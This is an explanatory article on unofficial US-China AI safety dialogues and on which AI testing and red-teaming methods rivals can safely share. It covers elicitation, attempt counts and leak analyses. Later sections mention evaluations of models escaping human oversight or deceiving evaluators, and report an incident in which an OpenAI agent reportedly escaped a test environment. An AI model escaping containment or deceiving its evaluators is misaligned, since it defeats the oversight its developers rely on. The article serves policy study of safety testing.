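# Unofficial international dialogues on AI safety and the exchange of evaluation and red-teaming practice

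## What these dialogues are and what testing practice there is to exchange

Unofficial international dialogues on AI safety are meetings outside government channels where scientists, former officials, think-tank researchers and company staff from different countries discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The best-documented ones bring together Americans and Chinese, often with participants from other countries, and one series has run since 2019. Testing comes up repeatedly because people need some way of finding out what an AI system can do and how it fails before they can agree that it is too dangerous to release or to put in a weapon. The countries that build the most capable systems have each developed their own ways of testing them.

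### Tracks and the Chatham House Rule

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 covers official talks between governments. Track 2 (or "Track II") covers unofficial talks between private citizens of different countries, many of them experts or former officials. *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses much the same definition. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some serving officials take part, as IAPS notes. In August 2026, Chinese government agencies and think tanks met the Asia Society and other Americans in Beijing for the third round of a China-US Track 1.5 dialogue, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

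Track 2 participants attend as private citizens, but their closeness to government varies. They can have close government contacts as long as they speak in a personal capacity, according to *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers by Guest, Aird and Heide (2023). The three expect Chinese participants to be closer to their government, on average, than American participants are to theirs. One of their examples is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading developer that is funded by the central and city governments and arguably has no American counterpart. This closeness may limit what Chinese delegates can say, and it affects how others interpret their statements.

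Organisers often hold such meetings under the Chatham House Rule, named after a London policy institute. Participants may use what they hear but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else present. A delegate can report that somebody argued for stricter testing, but not which laboratory the speaker came from. Chatham House treats "off the record" as stricter. In practice, organisers apply these terms more loosely. For example, delegates to an October 2025 meeting in Beijing talked off the record, but the organisers published both delegation lists along with the agreed text (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement*, 2025). Other organisers issue only a readout, a summary that does not reveal who said what.

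### Why governments allow it

Some government officials dislike citizens discussing dangerous technology with a rival country. Guest and colleagues warn that these officials may see such meetings as unauthorised attempts to influence foreign policy, and that participants' careers can suffer. Washington and Beijing have nevertheless let the meetings continue, for several reasons.

In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, gives two reasons for holding such talks unofficially. Governments can adopt or ignore the participants' ideas, and can deny any connection with them. Officials also lack the time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study of every question, so outsiders explore the questions for them.

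Unofficial talks can also help prepare for official ones. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams worked quietly partly so that their governments could gain confidence in dealing with each other directly, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the first official talks in May 2024. Participants can also pass information to their own governments. American participants in another series met Pentagon officials before a session in Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). One of them, a former senior official, assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting intelligence on the Americans, but did not mind because intelligence reports would get their points to Beijing faster.

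Unofficial talks also continue through disputes that stop official ones. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls in the newsletter *ChinaTalk* (September 2026) that China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Yaqi Li writes in the China Focus student prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) that the Brookings-Tsinghua meetings, funded by two private foundations, continued through that crisis and two changes of US administration.

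Institutions close to the Chinese and US governments have spoken well of the format. Beijing Review (2023), a Chinese state magazine, praised Track 2 for allowing honest conversation. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), Sandia National Laboratories, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, lists Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues with industry and technical experts among the next steps.

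### Who meets, and how often

The Brookings-Tsinghua series began in October 2019 and had held nine rounds by February 2024, according to *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Li puts the total at twelve by 2026. The series' main public product is a pair of parallel glossaries, one by each side. The American one is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024).

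Computer scientists lead a different series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The Safe AI Forum, which started inside the research group FAR.AI, hosts the series, as FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* describes.

Two further processes dealt with weapons. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, spent two years consulting Chinese, American and other experts on a draft code of conduct for military AI. In the second process, American, Indian, European and Chinese experts spent nearly two years on a white paper on testing. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, summarises the white paper. INHR, a non-governmental organisation with its own AI dialogue series, publishes the full text.

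The dialogues took up biology later. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) dates the first China-Western discussions of AI and biosecurity to 2024, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative launched its AI-Bio Forum and INHR added the subject to its series.

Some gatherings do not focus on the US and China. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) reports on the Athens Roundtable, which drew 140 participants to London in December 2025. AI Safety Connect meets twice a year, alongside AI summits and the UN General Assembly, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The Forum for Cooperation on AI keeps its speakers anonymous, but outsiders can read the briefing paper for its July 2026 session, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

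| Convener or series | Countries | Years | Subject | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings and Tsinghua CISS | US, China | Since October 2019 | AI in national security | Parallel glossaries |
| Safe AI Forum (IDAIS) | China, US, Canada and others | Since October 2023; five meetings | Extreme risks from advanced AI | Joint statements |
| Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | China, US, European and Latin American countries | Two-year process | Limits on military AI | Draft code of conduct |
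| Military testing dialogue (CNAS, INHR) | US, China, India, European countries | Nearly two years, to December 2024 | Testing of military AI | White paper with 22 practices |
| National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and China-US Green Fund | US, China | Eighth round October 2025 | Digital economy | Consensus agreement |
| China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue | US, China | Since 2023; third round August 2026 | Political trust, trade, AI | Chinese state media coverage |
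| The Future Society, with OECD and UNESCO (Athens Roundtable) | Many | Seventh edition December 2025 | AI governance and the rule of law | Report |

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, counted eight AI-focused dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022, including both Track 1.5 and Track 2, in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Only two concentrated on "frontier" safety, meaning the risks of the most capable general-purpose models and of specialised models in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. The figure seems to count series rather than meetings, since IDAIS had already met twice and appears as one dialogue. Concordia AI compares the eight with more than 40 US-China dialogues on all subjects, but they are not a true share of the 40 because they include China's talks with other Western countries.

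Kimmel's article credits Concordia AI with a newer count of 12 "Track IIs" between China and the West. The number has probably grown, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS also wrote in September 2026 of a growing number of Track 2 dialogues, but the size of the increase is unclear. Kimmel cites the count while describing unofficial dialogues on AI safety risks, and if all 12 are of that kind, the earlier figure to compare is two rather than eight. He also gives no start year and does not say whether the total includes Track 1.5 talks.

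Concordia AI's 2024 survey also found that participants were mainly foreign-policy and military experts, with fewer scientists, company representatives or specialists in biosecurity and cybersecurity. People who design and run AI tests professionally were therefore a minority in most of these dialogues, at least at that time.

### What a test of an AI system consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

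Testers have to start from a narrow risk. The American glossary from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue defines a catastrophic risk partly as the risk of an event that permanently harms at least 20% of a nation's population, and nobody can test a model for that directly. Testers instead choose one path to harm and one kind of person who might take it, such as someone with little training who wants to break into a hospital's network but would normally be unable to find a flaw in its software.

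They then write tasks that stand in for the hard steps. For the hospital case, a task might be to find and exploit a planted flaw in a copy of the software on an isolated computer. Testers can instead use sets of questions, which are quick to run and easy to repeat, though a correct answer is weaker evidence of real danger than a completed break-in. *The State of AI Safety in China* describes SALAD-Bench, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has more than 200 questions in categories including biological and chemical harms and cyberattacks. OpenEval, from Tianjin University, covers behaviour such as power-seeking.

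Much then depends on elicitation, which means using techniques such as prompting or extra training to bring out a model's best performance in a test. A model may fail when given only a question but succeed when it also has a worked example, a search tool and an hour to try things out. If a model refuses to answer, testers learn about its safeguards but not its underlying ability, so they may test capabilities on a version that doesn't refuse. A low score from weak elicitation is nearly worthless as evidence that a model lacks an ability, because users will have months after release to find prompts the testers missed.

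Testers can score a model automatically, for example with a program that checks whether it retrieved a hidden file, or they can rely on the judgement of experts or another AI model. They also have to decide whether to give partial credit for a half-finished task and how many attempts to allow.

The threshold comes last. It is the score at which somebody has to act by adding safeguards or by delaying or stopping a release. A red line is a behaviour or capability that AI systems should never be allowed to have or use. An early-warning threshold is set below the red line, at a tested level that signals a model may be getting close to it, so that there is still time to respond.

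A Chinese standard gives a simple example of scoring with a threshold. According to Concordia AI's 2024 report, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 requires developers of generative AI to check at least 4,000 samples from their training data, of which at least 96% must comply with its content rules. In a sample of exactly 4,000, up to 160 can fail. The check looks for unwanted content in the data rather than dangerous abilities in the model, but it is clear what result triggers action. If the samples are random, 4,000 of them give a pass rate near 96% a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.6 percentage points. For a capability test with 50 independent tasks and a score of 20%, the margin is about 11 points, which is wide enough to make most thresholds hard to apply.

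Red teaming is less scripted. A red team tries to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses before others do. The team decides which harm to look for and what access it will have, from a public chat window to the model's internal parameters. It tries attacks, varies the ones that partly work, and records what succeeded and how much effort it took. The developer fixes what it can, and the team tries again. Some red teaming crosses borders without any dialogue. For example, researchers at Tsinghua and the company RealAI studied how well Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V withstood attacks through images. If a red team finds no weaknesses, that shows little unless the team also reports its skills, hours spent and access.

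The same ideas apply to weapons. The international white paper on military AI recommends independent red teaming, specific tests for attacks on a system's data and models, and test conditions as close as possible to those of actual use.

### How two correct scores can disagree

If a model succeeds at a task in 20% of independent attempts, a team that allows one attempt reports 20%. Another team allows ten attempts and counts any success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so this team reports about 89%. In general, with a single-attempt success rate *p* and *k* attempts, the reported figure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

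Both teams have measured the same model correctly, but if each has promised to act at 50%, one releases it and the other raises the alarm. Even with fewer than ten attempts, the teams can reach opposite decisions, since three attempts give 49% and four give 59%.

The ten-attempt figure is the better guide to the risk from an attacker who can retry easily and can tell when an attempt has worked, while the 20% figure is better if a single failure would expose the attacker.

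The teams may also need to share their results for each task, because knowing how many attempts each team allowed is not always enough to convert one team's score into the other's. Suppose a model averages 20% on a set of 100 tasks with one attempt at each. If it has a 20% chance of solving each task, ten attempts raise its expected score to 89%. If it always solves the same 20 tasks and never the other 80, its score stays at 20%.

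Specialists call tests interoperable when different parties can compare the results even though the tests are not identical. To make this comparison, the parties must disclose attempts, prompts, tools and scoring rules. Some of these details can indicate how advanced the tested system is, which a government may not want a rival to know. Language is another obstacle because the Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety and AI security, as Concordia AI's 2024 report explains. Two delegates can therefore agree to compare "safety tests" and have different tests in mind.

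### What closed meetings leave behind

It is hard to establish whether delegates ever compare methods in this much detail, because the meetings are closed and most of the record comes from people with a stake in the talks. A joint statement shows what wording the participants were willing to sign, but not what they argued over, left out or did afterwards. Participants can describe how a discussion went and where people misunderstood each other, but they choose what to disclose. One former official told DefenseScoop anonymously that AI would probably not have reached the presidents' agenda in 2023 without Track 2 talks, but that official was vouching for his or her own work. A joint exercise can show that two teams can run the same test and where their results differ, though only on models and tasks harmless enough to share. Later policy can show that an idea from a dialogue appeared in a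 rule or standard, but seldom that the dialogue was the reason, since some of the same experts also advise their governments directly.

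## Analyses of which testing methods rivals can safely share

Outsiders cannot see how much delegates tell each other about their tests, but several analysts have worked out how much they could tell without harming their own country. The two most detailed studies focus mainly on the United States and China. Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams wrote the IAPS brief of May 2024 for people planning Track 2 meetings. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) covers joint research as well as talk.

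### Leaking a method and leaking a level

Guest and Williams worry about two kinds of leak. One, which they call proliferation, is the spread of information that helps others build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) abilities. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that score well. This makes a model easier to steer, which lowers the risk of accidents but also makes the model more useful for whatever its owner wants to do, including weapons work.

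The other kind is unintended capabilities disclosure, in which a rival learns how advanced a country's offensive or dual-use AI is, against the wishes of that country's government. This can happen without the rival learning anything about how to build such a system. A rival that learns the other side is strong in AI-assisted cyber defence can invest in better attacks or compete elsewhere. If it learns that the AI systems running power or water networks are fragile, it knows what to target. Uncertainty can also deter, so a rival that knows more may act more boldly.

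Delegates may disclose sensitive information deliberately, because they think openness builds trust, or by accident. Suppose someone from a developer mentions, without giving technical detail, that the company has started red teaming for a particular dangerous ability. Listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the company's models are close enough to having that ability to make the tests worth running. A sudden tightening of safety precautions gives a similar hint.

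The remark reveals less when such testing is common. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the company's models are close to the ability. If 90% of companies with such models test for it, and only 30% of other companies do, hearing about the tests raises the listener's estimate to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. If 80% of the other companies also test for it as a routine precaution, the estimate rises only to about 22%. Similarly, Guest and Williams write in a note that a delegate gives nothing away by mentioning a precaution that outsiders would have noticed anyway.

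They still count lessons about red teaming, dangerous-capability evaluations and outside audits among the lower-risk topics, as long as speakers keep to general practice. The risk grows with detail, since an exact account of how a developer audits a model for misuse could expose the model's architecture or training data.

The evidence that disclosure might also speed up an arms race is weak. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models of technology races. More disclosure makes a race more dangerous in one model, but in the other it does so only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of finishing first. Guest and Williams therefore base their argument on national security and leave the effect on racing open.

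### Tests for weapons and tests for escape

Guest and Williams separate evaluations of offensive abilities, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, from evaluations of abilities that would help a model escape human oversight, such as copying itself to a server its developer does not control. Their list of lower-risk topics includes technical details of the escape tests but not the weapons tests.

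Their reason is that a thorough test depends on elicitation. A good method of testing for weapons knowledge is therefore partly a way to make a model better at weapons, which a rival could use against the country that shared the method. It is much harder to see how a rival could weaponize a model's ability to evade its own operators. The rival would be the first to lose control of the model, and other countries would benefit if the rival's testers caught the problem in time.

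A further reason, given in a note, is that a government may not want a rival to be able to measure the rival's own offensive AI very well, because armed forces will find it hard to plan around a weapon if they do not know what it can do. But a rival that measures badly may also fail to notice that a model is too dangerous to release. Guest and Williams therefore allow that sharing even weapons-related tests might improve a country's security if a rival seemed likely enough to cause an accident and unlikely enough to attack, though they do not estimate how often that would be true.

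Escape tests are only relatively safe to share. Research on whether a model can operate alone for long periods, such as the work of the evaluation group METR, can also help people build better AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Some lessons about testing apply only to models above a certain capability level, so a delegate who shares them reveals that someone in their country has such a model.

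### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues start from four things that could go wrong when rivals cooperate on safety research:

- The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere.
- It could help the rival in particular to catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose secrets about some other strategic technology. A study of AI cyberattacks, for example, might require detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure.
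- It could give the rival an opportunity for sabotage, such as planting a hidden backdoor in software that the two sides build together.

They rate four areas of work against these risks. Verification means checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures, such as company safety frameworks or rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure covers shared software and computers, and evaluations are tests of AI systems. The table gives their ratings, with the safest area at the top.

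| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

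No rating is higher than moderate, and infrastructure is rated slightly worse than evaluations. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, each supported by about a paragraph of argument. The researchers do not claim that their list of risks is complete.

Protocols are relatively safe to share because they mostly record what everyone already knows. If two delegations agree that every test report should state how many attempts the model had, neither learns how to get a higher score. Verification is also relatively safe because the parties can agree in advance which claim to check. An inspector can confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computing power without discovering anything new about the model, whereas an evaluator has to find out what the model can do.

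Much of the difficulty in sharing testing methods safely comes from elicitation. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". This greatly improved performance on many tasks and was valuable to testers, and developers later built it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. Anyone who had shared it with a rival as a testing tip before it was public would have given that rival a general improvement in AI. It is hard to predict which of today's testing techniques will also turn out to improve AI generally.

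A precise test can also help someone who wants to build the dangerous ability into a model, because it shows after each change whether the model has come closer to having it. Tests in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology and cybersecurity contain a lot of specialist knowledge, which is why the rating in the third column is moderate. Joint testing adds the risk of giving a rival access to the model.

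These problems affect some evaluations more than others. Bucknall and colleagues see little risk in tests for false or biased content, or in research on the theory of evaluation. They also think rivals could share testing software without the dangers of sharing the methods that run on it. Early experiments suggest that a secure computing environment can hide test questions from the other party. Bucknall and colleagues say governments need not avoid cooperation on evaluations just because it is harder.

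### Where the two studies differ, and what they leave out

Both studies find written procedures safer to share than techniques, and both treat elicitation as a main danger. The two teams were not independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence. Siddiqui contributed ideas to the IAPS brief, one of the later paper's 22 authors works at IAPS, and the paper cites the brief. Siddiqui and another author also work at the Safe AI Forum, which hosts the IDAIS meetings and so has an interest in finding subjects that rivals can discuss. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the paper among its references.

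The studies use different criteria for intermediate cases. Guest and Williams judge a test by what a rival could do with the ability it measures, while Bucknall and colleagues consider how sensitive the field is and how closely the test depends on elicitation. Guest and Williams therefore consider tests of whether a model can deceive its overseers a good topic for sharing. Bucknall and colleagues make no special allowance for such tests, and any elicitation method involved would count against sharing them.

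The two publications also cover different risks. The third risk in the 2025 paper concerns secrets about technologies other than AI, and none of the four covers a rival learning how capable a country's models are. Two delegations could tell each other their test scores, pass all four checks, and still do what Guest and Williams warn against. The 2024 brief does not deal with sabotage, and it explicitly leaves aside espionage at the meetings. An organiser would therefore need to use both lists.

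Both studies acknowledge that they do not weigh these risks against the benefits of sharing. They can help a government rank topics but not decide whether to share anything, because they barely address what would happen if it shared nothing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes one such danger. A country that merely believes its rival is months away from artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, may act on the rumour and destabilise relations before any such system exists. The parts of government most likely to spread such fears are also secretive by default. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) points out that states have strategic reasons to hide the tasks, data and evaluation standards they use in diplomacy and intelligence, whereas researchers usually publish theirs.

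It is unclear how large this drawback is. Guest and Williams note in an appendix that better information corrects underestimates of a rival as well as overestimates. A country that learns it has underestimated its rival may start to race harder. They suspect that governments overestimate rivals more often, since security agencies tend to assume the worst, but ChatGPT seems to have taken many governments by surprise.

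### Illustration: one biology test in eight layers

In an invented example, a company wants to know whether its model would help people with some university training in biology complete parts of a dangerous project that they would otherwise fail. It recruits 40 volunteers and gives them harmless stand-in tasks. Half may use the model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. The company has decided to add safeguards before release if the model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points or more. Eight of the 20 volunteers with the model succeed, compared with three of the 20 without it. The difference is 25 points, so the company adds the safeguards.

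An employee of the company then attends a dialogue with experts from a rival country. The table shows what the experts would learn from each layer of the test.

| Layer | What the rival learns | Risk of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | How to read the company's reports | Very low |
| Risk scenario | Which attacker and which kind of harm worry the company | Low if the scenario is already public, higher if it is new and specific |
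| Procedure | How to set up a fair comparison | Low |
| Scoring rule | How much added danger the company will accept | Low on its own |
| Software | How to run and record the test | Low for general tools, apart from hidden code |
| Test questions and answers | Which steps experts find hard, and what a correct solution looks like | High |
| Elicitation method | How to get more out of its own models | High |
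| Results | How capable the model is, and where its safeguards fail | High for disclosure, low for proliferation |

Much of the vocabulary and many of the scenarios are no longer secret. According to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the Chinese standards committee, already mentions models deceiving evaluators and breaking out of test environments. But if a delegate keeps returning to a very specific scenario, such as one unusual route to a weapon, listeners may suspect that a model has recently made progress on it.

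Sharing only the procedure and the scoring rule could improve the company's test without revealing any of the biology questions. A visiting statistician would notice that groups of 20 are too small. The margin of error on the 25-point difference is about 27 points either way, so the result is compatible with the model giving no help. Using four times as many volunteers would halve the margin.

However, harmless layers can become revealing when combined. If the visitors know about the 20-point rule and then hear that the company added safeguards, they can work out that the model reached the threshold. A company that clears each item for discussion separately could miss this.

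Test questions can also end up in a model's training data. The model may then score well because it has seen the answers, and the test no longer measures its ability. Delegates could avoid both this problem and the weapons risk by writing sample questions on a harmless subject.

Singer (2026), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, makes much the same distinction in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. He would have the two countries discuss how best to structure red teams, but not explain how they prompt models to reveal sensitive data or share the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology.

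### "AI safety in parallel"

In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open an official dialogue on AI, so the question of what to share now concerned governments as well as private experts. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce the dangers of its own AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. The two would meet to exchange information about threats and ways to detect and reduce them, and any binding agreements would be a bonus.

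Sheehan, who also works at Carnegie, expects two benefits. Each side would get better at building safe systems, which matters to the other because an AI catastrophe could cross borders. Each would also know something about the other's precautions. Without any such information, he argues, leaders in both countries will assume that the other side has abandoned safety to win the race, a risk that the two earlier studies leave out of their ratings.

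The approach needs little trust because neither side gives anything up in return for a promise. The Americans cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say that they take a risk seriously and test for it. But a long conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about the problem, and Sheehan regards this as useful evidence for predicting what it will do. Discussing procedure may be enough to show this, because a team that has never run a comparison like the one in the illustration would struggle to explain how it chose its control group.

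He goes further than Guest and Williams on content. He thinks sharing approaches to testing for dangerous new capabilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control, could be among the most valuable results of engagement. He would leave the more sensitive exchanges to the official dialogue and the less sensitive ones to Track 2. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that if a technique makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt it. If direct technical exchange looks too risky, the two sides can fall back on broader approaches to testing.

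The rule is clear in principle but hard to apply, because nobody has a scale for measuring either percentage. The effect of some techniques on safety also depends on which danger is considered. For example, a better way to test whether a model can design a pathogen may make an accident less likely but a deliberate attack more likely, and a single figure for safety would hide that difference.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) adopt the "parallel" framing, which they credit to Sheehan. They want the two governments to use their official dialogue to compare testing protocols and red teaming for cyberattacks, for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and for failures in critical infrastructure. They point to the November 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Each government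 had its own reasons for the policy, and the two negotiated only when and how to announce it. MacCarthy and Schonander do not explain how experts could compare tests for weapons risks without revealing their elicitation methods.

Xiao (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua CISS and a Chinese participant in the Track 2 talks, also sees room for China and the United States to converge on evaluation methods and expectations for pre-release testing. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* suggests a technical working group that meets regularly. Xiao considers the main obstacles more political than technical, and says researchers need to be able to compare methods without fearing later travel problems or harm to their employers. Xiao does not say which methods China should keep secret, and this cannot be determined from the leak analyses by Western authors.

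### Seatbelts for a rival

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) contains the strongest argument against sharing technical methods. The more direct of its two parts is that an evaluation of a model's skill at cyberattacks can also help train that skill. A program that detects when a model has broken into a practice network can just as easily identify which attempts to reward during training.

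The other part applies even to methods that add nothing to a model's abilities. If American methods make Chinese AI more reliable, Chinese organisations, including the armed forces, may use it in more places. That would make China a stronger competitor, and systems that were somewhat safer but still unreliable could set off a military crisis. American officials once withheld a nuclear safety technology from Pakistan for a similar reason. The worry grows if, as CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) assumes, the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector", because a method that an American explains to a Chinese company could then reach the military.

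Sheehan's percentages show how the seatbelt effect could cancel a safety gain. Suppose that "25% safer" means that each use of a model is 25% less likely to cause an accident, and that "2% more capable" means that each accident does 2% more damage. Expected harm per use then falls to 0.75 × 1.02, or 76.5% of its former level. But if the rival uses the model over 31% more often as a result, total expected harm rises. None of these authors estimates how much more a country would use AI if it had better tests.

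The usual reply is that China's researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, so secrecy only delays them. RAND agrees this is partly true but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, particularly if progress speeds up.

Later evidence supports the reply for some layers of a test. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a Chinese institute that invites companies to register for its safety assessments. American experts would tell these teams little new by explaining how to organise such tests. Sharing unpublished elicitation methods is different, because the owner would lose a few months' advantage.

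The seatbelt argument is weaker for commercial AI than for military AI. CNAS counts at least seven Chinese developers with powerful systems that anyone can download, so a lack of American testing methods does not seem to be holding back releases. Military commanders may be more reluctant than commercial developers to rely on a system they cannot test properly, and better methods could change their minds.

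The disagreement is mainly about the technical detail of tests for dangerous capabilities. RAND recommends that Americans discuss risk management frameworks, the definition of red lines and incident reporting with Chinese experts, though it notes that some of these topics could also have a seatbelt effect. Bucknall and colleagues would classify most of these topics as protocols, the area they rate safest.

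### Whether the older judgements survive the models of 2026

Both studies appeared before AI systems became very good at cyberattacks. According to Singer, by May 2026 models including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades. In April, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos, so that they could strengthen their defences. By July the programme had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. MacCarthy and Schonander report that none of these organisations was Chinese and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

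The 2025 rating of "minimal to moderate" now looks too low for the risk that sharing cyber tests would help a rival. A better elicitation method that might have helped an earlier, weaker model solve a classroom exercise could help a Mythos-class model produce a working attack on software in real use. The test tasks have also become more sensitive, since a task built around a real, unpatched flaw reveals the flaw's location to the other side.

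The distinction between weapons tests and escape tests has weakened too. A model that copies itself to an outside server, which was Guest and Williams's example of escape, may need some of the same skills as a model that breaks into an enemy's network. Xiao mentions an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. The incident gives both countries a stronger reason to share what they know about escape, at least in general terms, but a detailed escape test would interest an attacker. The 2024 judgement holds up better for tests of whether a model deceives its evaluators, which are still difficult to use against another country.

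One older worry, that saying which dangers developers test for would reveal too much, has become less serious. Anthropic itself announced what Mythos could do, and official Chinese guidance names several of the dangers that Western developers test for. A delegate who says in late 2026 that a leading developer red-teams its models for cyberattacks reveals almost nothing, as in the 22% case above. Test results for unreleased models are still sensitive.

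The judgement that procedures are safe to share has held up best, and official plans seem consistent with it. In a speech on 10 November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the official dialogue to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The same day, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Neither announcement settles which parts of a test the two governments would show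 each other.

It is also unclear who would decide which methods can be shared. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution with both the skill to evaluate models and authority over national security. Singer suggests that American officials work closely with the developers, who know best which details are sensitive, but keep in mind that the companies have their own interests.

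## Comparisons of what American and Chinese developers and regulators test for

Two delegations have little reason to compare testing methods unless they want to test for some of the same things, and published documents give some idea of whether they do. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared what American and Chinese organisations had written by spring 2024 to find subjects the two countries could discuss. Chinese testing has since moved closer to American testing, more so in research laboratories than in companies.

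### Forty-four documents from 2024

The team collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024 and finished analysing them in June. The documents included laws, standards, government plans, company white papers and the technical papers that developers publish with new models. The team left out international declarations because it wanted to know what each country tells its own people rather than foreigners.

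Researchers fluent in both languages read every document line by line. They labelled each relevant passage by the risk or type of governance it covered, using categories adapted from AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI rules. The team then graded the two countries' overlap on each subject. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant some shared understanding with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

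| Subject | Overlap | Common ground | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Strong | A system should perform as required without failing | None of importance |
| Robustness | Moderate | A system should keep working in unusual conditions | Chinese authors may not use the same definition |
| Dangerous capabilities | Moderate | Concern about chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks | Americans write much more about persuasion, self-replication and escape from human control |
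| Evaluations | Moderate | Testing before and after release, by standard methods | What the tests look for |
| Adversarial testing, including red teaming | Moderate | Government requirements as well as voluntary company work | American rules focus on powerful general-purpose models, Chinese rules on AI of all kinds |
| External auditing | Moderate | Outside testers have a role | Americans prefer outside testers, while Chinese authors treat them as an option for companies that cannot do the work themselves |

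The Chinese requirements for adversarial testing were quite detailed. A 2023 national standard calls for service providers to test against attackers who can see only a model's inputs and outputs, attackers who control its internals, and cases in between. Tencent described an automated platform that simulates attacks through prompts. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed agencies to write red-teaming guidelines, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported red teaming in their model papers.

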